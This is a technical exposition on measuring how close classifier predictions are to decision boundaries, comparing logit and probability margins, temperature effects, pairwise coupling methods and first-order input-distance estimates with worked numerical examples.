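Both versions order the inputs correctly. The gap consists entirely of spread at x4 and entirely of shortfall at x3. At (0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.05), both parts are positive, with a spread of 1.386 and a shortfall of 1.253.

Dividing the gap in probabilities by √2 no longer always gives the distance to the boundary, but it does give a lower limit. For x3 the result is 0.460, but the nearest point of the A/B boundary is 0.531 away, because the probabilities of A and B both have to rise to equal that of C.

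### Extreme scores and jumping gradients

The subset gap depends only on the highest score overall and the lowest in S. For S = {A, B, C}, the predictions (0.45, 0.45, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.70, 0.14, 0.14, 0.02) both have a logit gap of ln 5, or 1.609. In the first, A and B tie and only C is behind, while in the second, B and C are both behind A.

This also affects a search that follows the gradient. The derivative of the logit gap is +1 for the leading class, −1 for the lowest class in S and 0 for every other class. The gradient therefore doesn't fade far from the boundary. At (0.001, 0.001, 0.997, 0.001), the derivative for whichever of A and B counts as the lowest is −1, compared with about −0.002 for the gap in probabilities. But the gradient doesn't shrink near the boundary either, so fixed-size steps overshoot. It also changes abruptly when a different class takes the lead or becomes the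 lowest in S. At x3, a step that raises A makes B the lowest, the next step raises B, and the search zigzags.

*Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in training. A perceptron is a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the input. Its standard loss is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the right one, so each mistake changes the weights of only those two classes. If training starts with all weights at zero, every class ties, the loss is zero and no weight ever changes.

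A smooth version replaces the maximum and the minimum with sums of exponentials:

G_τ = τ ln Σ_k exp(z_k/τ) + τ ln Σ_{a in S} exp(−z_a/τ) − 2τ ln |S|

The first term approximates the maximum, the second approximates minus the minimum, and the third removes the offset that the first two leave when the classes in S tie. The number τ sets the amount of smoothing, and G_τ approaches the subset gap as τ approaches zero. At τ = 1, the first term is the negative energy, a common confidence score. *The Margin Knows the Background* describes it as a smooth version of the highest logit. Every class now contributes to the gradient, so at x3 A and B rise together.

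| Input | Subset gap (logits) | G_τ at τ = 0.1 | G_τ at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.329 |
| x3 | 2.015 | 1.946 | 1.609 |
| x4 | 0.916 | 0.778 | 0.223 |

Too much smoothing causes the same problem as KL(u‖p). At τ = 1, x2 scores higher than x4, and its score of 0.329 equals the outside-mass term from the previous section. At τ = 0.1, the order is correct and x2's score is close enough to zero for most purposes.

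If the score has to be exactly zero on the boundary, a sum of squares works better. It adds the squared difference between each logit in S and the average logit of S, plus the squared excess of each logit outside S that is above that average. The sum is zero only when the classes in S tie and no other class scores higher. It gives 0.0009, 0, 4.06 and 0.42 for the four inputs. Its gradient is continuous but shrinks toward zero near the boundary.

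### Temperature can reverse the ranking

Dividing all logits by T divides every logit margin by T, which preserves the order of the margins. The same is true of the subset gap in logits. Thresholds must also be divided by T, so a cut-off of 0.10 at T = 1 corresponds to 0.05 at T = 2.

Probability margins can change order when the temperature changes. Suppose a 19-class classifier makes two predictions, u and v. The prediction u (not the balance point here) is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), with almost nothing on the other sixteen classes. The prediction v gives 0.20 to one class, 0.12 to another and 0.04 to each of the remaining seventeen. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the temperature can be changed without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

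| Prediction | Probability margin, T = 1 | Probability margin, T = 0.5 | Logit margin, T = 1 | Logit margin, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.10 | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| v | 0.08 | 0.314 | 0.511 | 1.022 |

By the probability margin, v looks closer to a boundary at T = 1, but u looks closer at T = 0.5. By the logit margin, u is closer at both temperatures. The reversal occurs because the probability margin, p_a(1 − exp(−m)), depends on p_a as well as m. In v, the top class is well ahead of the runner-up in relative terms, but at T = 1 seventeen minor classes hold 0.68 of the probability and limit p_a to 0.20. At T = 0.5 their share falls to 0.33 and p_a rises to 0.49.

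The top probability has the same weakness. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example with three images:

- Image A: (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05)
- Image B: (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20)
- Image C: (0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06)

Ranked from most to least confident by top probability, the images are A, B, C at T = 1; B, A, C at T = 0.3; and A, C, B at T = 3. Their logit margins at T = 1 are 0.118 for A, 0.693 for B and 0.236 for C, so A is the closest to a boundary at every temperature, even though it has the highest top probability at T = 1.

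Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that temperature scaling makes stated confidence more accurate but rarely changes the ranking of predictions. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, regard the sensitivity of softmax scores to the scale of the logits as a critical problem, and propose margins on raw logits instead. These positions are compatible because a reversal requires two inputs that differ considerably in how much probability their minor classes hold, and a dataset may contain few such pairs. Still, the logit margin avoids the risk of reversals and takes no more computation.

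Rachkovskij and colleagues avoid dependence on the size of the scores differently, with a multiplicative margin that requires the right class's score to exceed the others by a fixed fraction of itself. Its suitability for a neural classifier depends on whether it is applied to logits or probabilities. On logits, the fraction (z_a − z_b)/z_a doesn't change with temperature, but it does change when the same amount is added to every logit, even though the prediction stays the same. With logits of 2.2 for chicken and 1.0 for cat, the fraction is 0.55, and adding 5 to both lowers it to 0.17. On probabilities, the fraction equals 1 − exp(−m), where m is the logit margin, so it ranks inputs exactly as m does.

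Changing the temperature also leaves the boundary in place. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class, apart from adding the same amount to every logit. Matrix scaling, which recalibrates a classifier by mixing its logits with learned weights, can move the boundary and change an input's predicted class.

### Margins measured from the true class

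Much of the older literature measures margins from the true class instead of the predicted one. Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues (2015), in *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings*, compare three definitions for a classifier that takes a weighted vote among many simpler ones, so that a class's score is its share of the vote:

- Breiman's margin, proposed for random forests, is the share of the true class minus the largest share of any other class.
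- The strength against class c is the share of the true class minus the share of c.
- The ω-margin is the share of the true class minus a fixed threshold, 1/ω.

Treat the four example predictions as vote shares and suppose that A is always the true class:

| Input | Breiman's margin | Strength against B | Strength against C | ω-margin, ω = 2 | ω-margin, ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
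| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| x3 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| x4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Breiman's margin is the smallest of the strengths, and it is positive exactly when the true class wins outright. The ω-margin is less precise. A class with more than half the vote must win, and in a four-way vote a class with less than a quarter must lose. Between those limits, where both x1 and x2 fall, the result depends on how the other classes split the remaining vote. With two classes, both limits are one half, and all three definitions have the same sign.

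Laviolette and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they want a margin that an algorithm can optimise. Their C-bound limits a classifier's error rate to at most 1 − (mean margin)²/(mean squared margin), as long as the mean margin is positive. The bound holds for Breiman's margin, but the maximum in that margin's definition makes it hard to minimise. Using strengths turns the bound into a sum of ratios, which is also hard to minimise. The ω-margin is linear in the votes and gives a workable algorithm. The bound can be loose when margins vary. If half of all inputs look like x1 and half like x4, every prediction is correct, but the bound on the error rate with Breiman's margin is 45%.

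A margin measured from the true class shows how far a correct prediction is from being wrong, or a wrong one from being right. At x3 Breiman's margin is −0.65, while the top-two margin is +0.65, because C leads by that much whether or not C is correct. Closeness to the boundary doesn't depend on the label, so the top-two margin and the subset gap are the ones to use for measuring it. Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020), in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks*, speed up training by picking the examples nearest a boundary. They measure nearness without the label, using the difference between the top two scores, scaled by the network's last-layer weights.

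### The decision potential surface of a language model

In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang and colleagues go beyond single tokens and treat each complete output as a class. They define the potential of a prompt x as:

Φ(x) = ( ln P(y1 | x) − ln P(y2 | x) )²

Here y1 and y2 are the most likely and second most likely outputs. For a single token, the potential Φ is the squared logit margin, which can be computed exactly because the model already computes every logit. For longer outputs, Φ is still zero on the boundary and nowhere else, but it is impossible to find y1 and y2 by checking every output. An 8-billion-parameter model that can write 32,768 tokens has about 10^169,790 possible outputs.

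The approximation draws K outputs at random from the model and uses the two most likely ones in the sample. The paper's most useful guarantee separates finding good candidates from measuring the gap between them. Let Δ be the true gap, before squaring, and choose a tolerance η. If the sample contains y1 and at least one output whose log-probability is within η of y2's, the sampled gap lies between Δ and Δ + η. The error in Φ is then at most η(2Δ + η). The sample meets this condition with probability at least:

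1 − (1 − P1)^K − (1 − P2)^K

P1 is the probability of y1, and P2 is the combined probability of all the outputs near enough to y2. If y1 has probability 0.05 and y2 has 0.04, 93 samples are enough to find both with 95% probability. The estimate is exact when both are found.

The paper's other bounds are less reliable. The error they allow shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the maximum of a sample. Suppose y1 has probability 0.5, y2 has 0.001 and every other output has one billionth. With K = 100, the sample misses y2 about 90% of the time, and Φ then comes out as 401 instead of 39. The stated bound allows an error of only about 109 with roughly 90% confidence. A sample that misses a rare runner-up makes the prompt look farther from the boundary than it is.

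In experiments with a small Llama model, Liang and colleagues used an estimate from 20,000 samples as the reference. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases. An error below 64 can still be large because Φ is the square of the gap. A prompt exactly on the boundary could have an estimated gap of almost 8, as if y1 were nearly 3,000 times as likely as y2. In a separate test on five models, estimates from 1,000 samples matched those from 2,500 to machine precision. This suggests that both samples had the same top two outputs, but they could both have missed a more likely one.

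The experiments also use nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If one token has 95%, the sampler always picks it, so taking more samples won't produce an alternative at that step.

The gap is even harder to measure for long outputs. In a test that allowed up to 8,000 tokens, the most likely output of Llama-3.1-8B had an average probability of 5.86 × 10⁻¹³. At that probability, the guarantee requires about six trillion samples. For such outputs, Liang and colleagues recommend measuring the gap one token at a time, given the preceding text.

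They also argue that temperature rescales Φ without moving the boundary. This is true for one token but not when temperature is applied to each token of a longer output, as it is in practice. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations have probability 0.5 each, and after B they have 0.8 and 0.2. The most likely output starts with B and has probability 0.32, while the two outputs starting with A have 0.30 each. At T = 0.5, the outputs starting with A rise to 0.346 each and the previous leader falls to 0.290. The two outputs starting with A now tie for most likely, so the prompt is exactly on a boundary. The ranking can change because each step has its own normaliser, and the normalisers don't cancel when comparing outputs that start differently. Mattei and Loureiro make the general point that adjusting each token's temperature is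 not the same as adjusting the temperature of whole outputs.

Many prompts with a low potential, and so near a boundary, may lie between two wordings of the same answer. Where Φ was below 0.1, the top two outputs differed by an average of only 15% in normalised edit distance, a measure of how much of one text must change to produce the other. Where Φ was below 10, they differed by 32%. This matters for the paper's main application, which compares models on harmful prompts before and after safety training. The trained models have broad regions of low potential, which Liang and colleagues interpret as favouring refusal. But a low potential only shows that two outputs are almost equally likely, and they could be two refusals, two harmful answers or one of each.

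## Measuring closeness with binary comparisons of pairs of classes

The logit margin has no upper limit, so a single value is hard to interpret. We can also compare classes A and B using the probability that the input belongs to A, given that it belongs to one of the two.

### Pairwise probability and confusion distance

The pairwise probability of class a against class b is a's share of the probability that the two hold together:

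q_ab = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

With softmax, the ratio p_b / p_a equals exp(−(z_a − z_b)), so dividing the top and bottom by p_a gives:

q_ab = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_a − z_b)))

This is the logistic function of the logit difference. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two classes tie.

*GASTeNv2*, by Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, measures how close an image is to a two-class classifier's boundary by the distance between the classifier's output probability and 0.5. The paper calls this the confusion distance, a term from *GASTeN* (2023), an earlier method for generating ambiguous images. For a pair of classes within a multiclass classifier, the equivalent is |q_ab − 0.5|.

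| Input | q_AB | Confusion distance | Absolute logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.511 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| x2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.916 |

The last two columns rank inputs in the same order because the logistic function is increasing and symmetric about zero. For a softmax classifier, the confusion distance therefore gives no information beyond the logit difference of the same pair. Like the logit difference, it does not depend on irrelevant classes, and it ranks inputs in the same order when the temperature changes.

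Teixeira and colleagues treat a confusion distance below 0.1, which means a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, as low confidence. In a pair, one class can then be up to 1.5 times as probable as the other. Setting T = 0.5 raises the confusion distance of x4 from 0.214 to 0.362, so this cut-off has to change with the temperature, as a cut-off on the logit margin does.

The confusion distance also flattens far from a tie. Logit differences of 5 and 10 give confusion distances of 0.493 and 0.49995. When q_ab is 0.999, its derivative with respect to a's logit is only 0.001, while the derivative of the logit difference is always 1. The logit difference is therefore the better search objective, though the confusion distance is easier to read.

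### Removing the false alarm at x3

The zero for x3 is a false alarm, because A and B tie there but the classifier predicts another class. Checking whether the predicted class belongs to the pair rules out such false alarms. The inputs x1, x2 and x4 pass this check, and x3 fails.

The check gives only a yes or no, but comparing the leading class with the lower-scoring member of the pair gives a number for x3. C has probability 0.75 and A has 0.10, so the pairwise probability is 0.882 and the confusion distance is 0.382. The other three inputs keep their values because their leading class is already in the pair. This version of the distance equals the logistic function of the subset gap in logits, minus 0.5.

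### Three or more chosen classes

A set S with three classes has three pairs, and their confusion distances need to be combined into one number. The minimum, the mean and the maximum give different results. For S = {A, B, C}:

| Prediction (A, B, C, D) | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| (0.60, 0.19, 0.19, 0.02) | 0 | 0.173 | 0.259 |
| (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

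The minimum measures closeness to the nearest boundary between any two classes in S, so it is zero whenever two of them tie. The zero is correct in the first row, where A and B share the lead. In the second row, B and C tie far below A, so the zero is a false alarm. Checking that S contains the predicted class would not catch this, because A is in S. The minimum should cover only pairs that include the predicted class, which gives 0.259 in the second row.

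The maximum is zero only where all the classes in S tie, so it describes the junction where all the chosen regions meet. The largest difference is always between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes in S, so the maximum ranks inputs exactly as the subset gap does when the predicted class is in S. If the predicted class is outside S, the maximum can be zero even when the input is not close to the junction.

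The mean is also zero only when all classes in S tie, but its other values do not correspond to the distance from any particular boundary. It ranks the second row as closer than the first, although the first is exactly on the A/B boundary. It can also be small when one class is much less probable than the rest. If S has 20 classes and 19 of them tie while the other has almost no probability, that class appears in only 19 of the 190 pairs, so the mean is about 0.05, while the maximum is almost 0.5.

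The number of pairs is |S|(|S| − 1)/2, which is 3 for three classes, 45 for ten, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. With a softmax classifier, most of these comparisons are unnecessary, because the maximum can be computed from just the highest and lowest logits in S, and the corrected minimum from just the two highest. The number of pairs becomes a problem when each comparison requires its own model.

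### Mimicry's dynamic confidence balance

Weißl and colleagues guide Mimicry's search with a relative of the confusion distance, which they call the dynamic confidence balance. It compares the probability of the original class, p_a, with that of each rival class in a set J:

Σ_{b in J} |p_a − p_b| / ( |J| × (p_a + Σ_{b in J} p_b) )

Mimicry uses one rival, the second most probable class. The formula then becomes |p_a − p_b| / (p_a + p_b), which equals |2q_ab − 1|, or twice the confusion distance. With A as the original class and B as the rival, the formula gives 0.021, 0, 0 and 0.429 for the four inputs, so it produces the same false alarm at x3.

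The paper describes a score that rises as the classes' probabilities become more equal and make up more of the total. Its formula instead gives a score that falls to zero as the classes approach a tie, so a search for boundary inputs has to minimise it.

The denominator also does not improve the score of a prediction that leaves little probability to other classes. At an exact tie the numerator is zero, so x2 and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) both score zero. Away from a tie, multiplying the probabilities of all the compared classes by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on their ratios. A search that reaches x2 has a perfect score on this objective, although x2 is still 0.286 from the balance point, the target in Mimicry's evaluation.

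With several rivals, the result also depends on which class is the original, because the formula never compares the rivals with one another. For (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) and classes A, B and C, the result is 0.167 if the original class is A and 0.333 if the original class is C.

### Comparisons from separately trained models

Pairwise probabilities carry new information when they come from models trained on the pair. This approach grew out of support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat surface and do not extend to more classes in an obvious way. The one-against-one scheme trains a separate classifier for each pair, using only examples of those two classes. *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation* (2022) reports that, for one type of support vector machine, the computation needed to estimate all class probabilities jointly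 grows exponentially with the number of classes, while the computation for the pairwise approach grows only polynomially.

*Pairwise coupling of convolutional neural networks for better explicability of classification systems* (Šuch, Tinajová and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks trained on only two classes separate them better than an ordinary softmax network. The experiments used Fashion MNIST, which contains small images of ten kinds of clothing, and trained networks of several sizes for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Each network started with some or all of the weights of a ten-class network. The largest, with 1.2 million parameters, were in effect copies of the ten-class network fine-tuned on two classes. These and the mid-sized networks, with about 134,000 parameters, were more accurate on pairs than the pairwise probabilities of the ten-class network, while networks with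 about 43,000 parameters were less accurate.

Network size made a clear difference for only six pairs, four of which involved shirts. The 45 mid-sized networks that produced the improvement also have, together, about five times as many parameters as the single ten-class network.

An output of 0.5 from a pair model shows that the input is on that model's boundary, which may not match the ten-class network's boundary. If the ten-class network makes the decisions, its logits are the right ones for measuring how close an input is to changing class. The pair model is more useful for judging which of the two classes is correct.

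Pair models also have a counterpart to the inactive tie. A classifier trained only on A and B still gives an answer for an input from C, and that answer can be anything. Galar, Fernández and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic classifier selection for One-vs-One strategy*, call such a classifier non-competent. With ten classes, only nine of the 45 pair classifiers have training examples from the input's true class, and identifying those nine would require already knowing that class. Galar and colleagues therefore look at the training examples nearest to the input and use only the classifiers for pairs of classes found among them.

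### Combining inconsistent pairs into one distribution

Pairwise probabilities from a softmax classifier are always consistent because they all come from one distribution, but those from separately trained models can be inconsistent. *Classification by Pairwise Coupling* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1998) gives an example in which class 1 is favored over class 2 with probability 0.9, class 2 over class 3 with probability 0.7, and class 3 over class 1 with probability 0.6. No set of class probabilities can produce this cycle. In general, K classes have only K − 1 free probabilities, which must match K(K − 1)/2 pairwise values.

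Each class in the example wins once, so counting wins gives a tie. If only K − 1 of the comparisons are used, the result depends on which ones. The comparisons 1–2 and 2–3 give (0.86, 0.10, 0.04), making class 1 the most probable, while 1–2 and 1–3 give (0.38, 0.04, 0.57), making class 3 the most probable.

Pairwise coupling looks for the single distribution that best fits all the comparisons. Hastie and Tibshirani minimise the KL divergence between the observed pairwise probabilities and those that the distribution implies, summed over all pairs. Their procedure has three steps:

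1. Start with any positive probabilities, such as one third each.
2. For each class in turn, add up its observed pairwise probabilities against all rivals, and do the same for its implied ones. Multiply the class's probability by the ratio of the first total to the second.
3. Rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeat until every ratio is 1.

Class 1 has an observed total of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and an initial implied total of 1.0, so its probability first rises by 30%. At convergence, the two totals are equal for every class. If all pairs have equal weight, the final probabilities therefore have the same order as the observed totals, which are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for classes 1, 2 and 3. Hastie and Tibshirani report a solution of (0.47, 0.25, 0.28), but running the steps to full convergence gives (0.48, 0.24, 0.28).

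Wu, Lin and Weng (2004), in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, use least squares instead. If a distribution matched every comparison exactly, q_ba × p_a would equal q_ab × p_b for each pair, so they minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. They only need to solve a set of linear equations to do this, and LIBSVM, a popular software library for support vector machines, uses the method. Šuch and colleagues also test a third method, Bayes covariant coupling, which applies least squares to the log-odds, ln(q_ab/q_ba). It averages each class's log-odds against all classes, counting zero for the class itself, and then applies softmax to the averages.

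| Coupling method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Least squares | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Bayes covariant | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

All three coupling methods predict class 1, but the logit margin under Bayes covariant coupling is about 2.5 times the margin under least squares. The three methods recover the same distribution when the pairwise comparisons are consistent with each other, but otherwise the measured closeness to the boundary depends on the method.

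An experiment by Šuch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They took a T-shirt image that one set of pair networks classified as a T-shirt with 95% probability and another classified as a shirt with 98%. They built 100 new classifiers by choosing each pairwise output at random from one of the two sets. The probability of "T-shirt" was mostly close to 0 or 1 under least squares, depending on which set supplied the T-shirt/shirt comparison, but was spread between 0.1 and 0.9 under Bayes covariant coupling.

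Coupling can also reject a class that wins all its comparisons. In a four-class example from Hastie and Tibshirani, class 1 beats classes 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 0.56, 0.51 and 0.60, but class 2 beats class 3 with a probability of 0.96. The coupled distribution is (0.29, 0.34, 0.16, 0.21), so class 2 wins. If the input belongs to class 1, the deciding 0.96 comes from a non-competent classifier, meaning one trained on no examples of the input's class. Galar and colleagues argue that such classifiers do no harm under any method of combining outputs, as long as the competent ones are right. This is true of voting, because the true class then wins all K − 1 of its comparisons and no other class can win more than K − 2, but the example shows that it is not true of coupling.

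The amount of disagreement between pairs can help detect inputs that belong to none of the classes. Šuch and colleagues gave handwritten digits to their clothing classifiers and measured how far the pairwise outputs were from any consistent set. The distance in log-odds clearly separated digits from clothing, while the least-squares distance left considerable overlap. A single softmax network can't be used this way because its pairwise probabilities are always consistent.

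### One-against-all conversion

The one-against-all scheme trains one classifier per class to separate that class from all the others, so K classes need only K models. *Reducing multiclass to binary by coupling probability estimates* (Zadrozny, 2001) extended coupling to this scheme and to any other way of splitting the classes into two groups.

A one-against-all output of 0.5 marks the boundary between one class and all the others combined, not its boundary with another particular class. Merging the softmax probabilities of B, C and D amounts to comparing A's probability with a fixed threshold of 0.5, as the ω-margin with ω = 2 does, so it misses the boundary between A and a particular class, and x2 does not score zero. A classifier trained on A against the rest learns its own boundary, which may differ from the multiclass one.

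*Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2022) uses binary comparisons of pairs of classes to make a method designed for two classes work with more. The method, Monte Carlo adversarial uncertainty, makes several copies of an input, shifted slightly towards and away from the decision boundary. It then measures how much their predictions disagree by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The result is high if the classifier confidently predicts A for some copies and B for others. If it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each for every copy, the result is zero, even though the input is on the boundary.

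With two classes, there is only one boundary to move towards. For more classes, Alarab and Prakoonwit first shifted each input towards and away from its predicted class, ignoring the others. They tested this method on Cora, a network of 2,708 academic papers in seven subjects, with six types of graph neural network. It performed poorly with one type, LEConv, which they attribute to the shifted copies often staying inside the original class. The method uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so the direction of the shift is imprecise, and when an input has several boundaries around it, the shift may not cross any of them.

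Alarab and Prakoonwit then retrained LEConv to separate the class with the most errors from the other six. The method did better on this binary task than the three alternatives they tested, with an AUC of 0.889. AUC here is the chance that a wrong prediction receives a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This result covers only one class's boundary, and the retrained network solves a different problem, so it does not show how well the method would work on all seven subjects. On handwritten digits, the method reached an AUC of 0.98 with all ten classes, without conversion to a binary task. Having several boundaries therefore does not by itself make the method fail, and Alarab and Prakoonwit say they do not know when the multiclass version will work.

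## Estimating the distance in input or feature space

None of the measures so far gives the size of the input change needed to reach the boundary. The logit margin is about 21 times as large at x4 as at x1, but x4 is still closer to the boundary if changing its pixels moves the logit difference 22 times as fast as changing those of x1.

For a change δ to the input x, the input distance is:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ is on the boundary

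*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls this distance the input margin to distinguish it from the logit margin. The norm ‖δ‖ defines the size of the change. Common choices are the Euclidean norm, the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any one pixel), and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). A change of 0.1 to one pixel has the same Euclidean norm as a change of 0.01 to each of a hundred pixels, but it is ten times as large in the ℓ∞ norm and a tenth as large in the ℓ1 norm.

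*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance to the boundary between two classes as the size of the smallest change that makes their scores equal. This definition includes inactive ties, so x3 is at distance zero from the A/B boundary.

The nearest tie between the predicted class and any rival is always active, meaning that no other class scores higher there. Suppose instead that the nearest tie for predicted class a is with b, but a third class c scores higher than both at that point. Since a scores higher than c at the input, their scores must be equal somewhere on the straight line between the input and that point. This tie is nearer than the one with b, which contradicts the assumption. Only a search restricted to a chosen S needs a separate check that the tie is active.

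### The exact distance for linear scores

Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights w_a for class a. A change δ then alters the gap z_a − z_b by (w_a − w_b)·δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ times ‖δ‖. A tie requires the alteration to equal the whole gap, so the smallest change has size:

d = |z_a − z_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

The change reaches this minimum when it points along the weight difference, at right angles to the boundary.

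For other norms, the numerator stays the same and the denominator uses the dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For a gap of 2 and a weight difference of (3, 4) across two pixels, the Euclidean distance is 2/5 = 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 2/7 ≈ 0.286, and the ℓ1 distance is 2/4 = 0.5. Under ℓ∞, both pixels can change by the full amount, so their weights are added. Under ℓ1, the smallest change alters only the pixel with the larger weight.

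*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) finds the nearest flat face of a region by computing this ratio for every rival class and taking the smallest. The nearest face may not be the runner-up's. For example, if A leads B by 1 with a weight difference of norm 1, and leads C by 2 with a weight difference of norm 4, then the boundary with B is 1 away and the boundary with C is only 0.5 away.

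### The first-order estimate for a network

A neural network's logits are not linear in the input, but close to a given input they are approximately linear. The gradient of the logit difference, ∇(z_a − z_b), then plays the part of the weight difference:

d ≈ |z_a − z_b| / ‖∇(z_a − z_b)‖*

The star marks the dual norm. Consider two inputs:

| | Logit gap | Gradient norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
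| First input | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Second input | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The second input has half the logit gap of the first but is four times as far from the boundary. Experiments are needed to determine how often output margins and distance rank inputs differently in real networks.

Temperature has no effect on an estimate computed from logits, because it divides the gap and the gradient by the same number. Using probabilities instead of logits does change the estimate. With two classes and linear logits, the formula is exact on logits, but on probabilities it gives the true distance multiplied by sinh(m)/m, where m is the logit margin. At m = 1 the result is 18% too large, and at m = 5 it is almost 15 times the true distance, because the probabilities have flattened out.

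Even on logits, the estimate can be too large or too small. Suppose the input is a single number t, currently 0, and the gap between the two classes is 2 − t − t². The gap reaches zero at t = 1, so the true distance is 1. At t = 0 the gap is 2 and its slope is −1, so the estimate is 2. If the gap is 2 − 3t + t² instead, the true distance is still 1, but the slope at t = 0 is −3, so the estimate is 0.67.

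Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, compared the estimate with a careful search on two groups of ten image classifiers, using 500 training images per network. The average estimate was too large for all ten networks in the group trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but close to the search result in the other group. For individual images, the estimate was accurate when the boundary was near and less reliable when it was far, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. Earlier work on fully connected networks had found only underestimates at larger distances, so correcting the estimate by a fixed factor isn't safe.

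### Training with the estimate, and distance in features

Elsayed and colleagues built the first-order estimate into a training loss. For a correctly classified example, the loss is zero if the estimated distance to the boundary with a rival class is at least a chosen γ, and otherwise it is γ minus that distance. For a misclassified example, the loss is γ plus the distance. To save computation, they treated the gradient norm as a constant when updating the weights. Training still took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

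The benefit depended on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Euclidean version reached 96.4% test accuracy when 80% of the training labels were wrong, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. Both reached 99.4% when the labels were correct.

The same formula gives the feature distance at any internal layer if the gradient is taken with respect to that layer's activations. The logits are linear functions of the features at the last layer before them, so the linear formula is exact there. Computing feature distance at this layer therefore takes little compute, and some detectors of uncertain inputs rely on it. However, the nearest tie in feature space may be a point that no input produces. For example, many networks use activations that are never negative, but the formula may place the tie at a point with a negative activation.

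Feature distance also depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every feature distance at that layer ten times larger. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel therefore divide each feature distance by the total variance of the layer's features before comparing networks (*Input margins can predict generalization too*, 2023).

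### Joint distance for several classes

If S has three or more classes, the target is the junction where all of them tie. Choose one class a in S as a reference. Put its gaps to the other classes in S into a list g, and put the corresponding weight differences into the rows of a matrix A. With linear scores, a change δ closes every gap at once if:

Aδ = −g

Any part of δ at right angles to all the rows of A adds length without affecting the gaps, so the shortest solution is a combination of the rows, δ = Aᵀu. Substituting this gives AAᵀu = −g, so u = −(AAᵀ)⁻¹g. The squared length of δ is uᵀAAᵀu, and the joint distance is therefore:

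d = √( gᵀ (AAᵀ)⁻¹ g )

With a single rival, this reduces to the earlier formula. With two rivals whose weight differences are perpendicular unit vectors, AAᵀ is the identity matrix. Gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 then give a distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

The joint distance depends strongly on the angle between the weight differences. The two separate distances are 0.3 and 0.4 throughout. If the cosine of the angle is 0.8, a change that closes one gap also closes most of the other, and the joint distance drops to 0.401. If it is −0.8, closing one gap widens the other, and the joint distance rises to 1.108. The joint distance can't be smaller than the larger of the separate distances, but they set no upper limit on it. If the weight differences are parallel, AAᵀ has no inverse, and the classes may never tie jointly.

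The formula contains no condition on classes outside S, so we need to compute every logit at x + δ to check whether an outside class scores higher than the tied ones. For example, suppose there are three input values, the weight differences for the two rivals are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the gaps are again 0.3 and 0.4. The solution is δ = (−0.3, −0.4, 0). If an outside class D starts 0.6 behind the reference class, with a weight difference of (1, 1, 1), then δ reduces D's deficit by 0.7. D ends up 0.1 ahead of the tied classes, so the tie is inactive.

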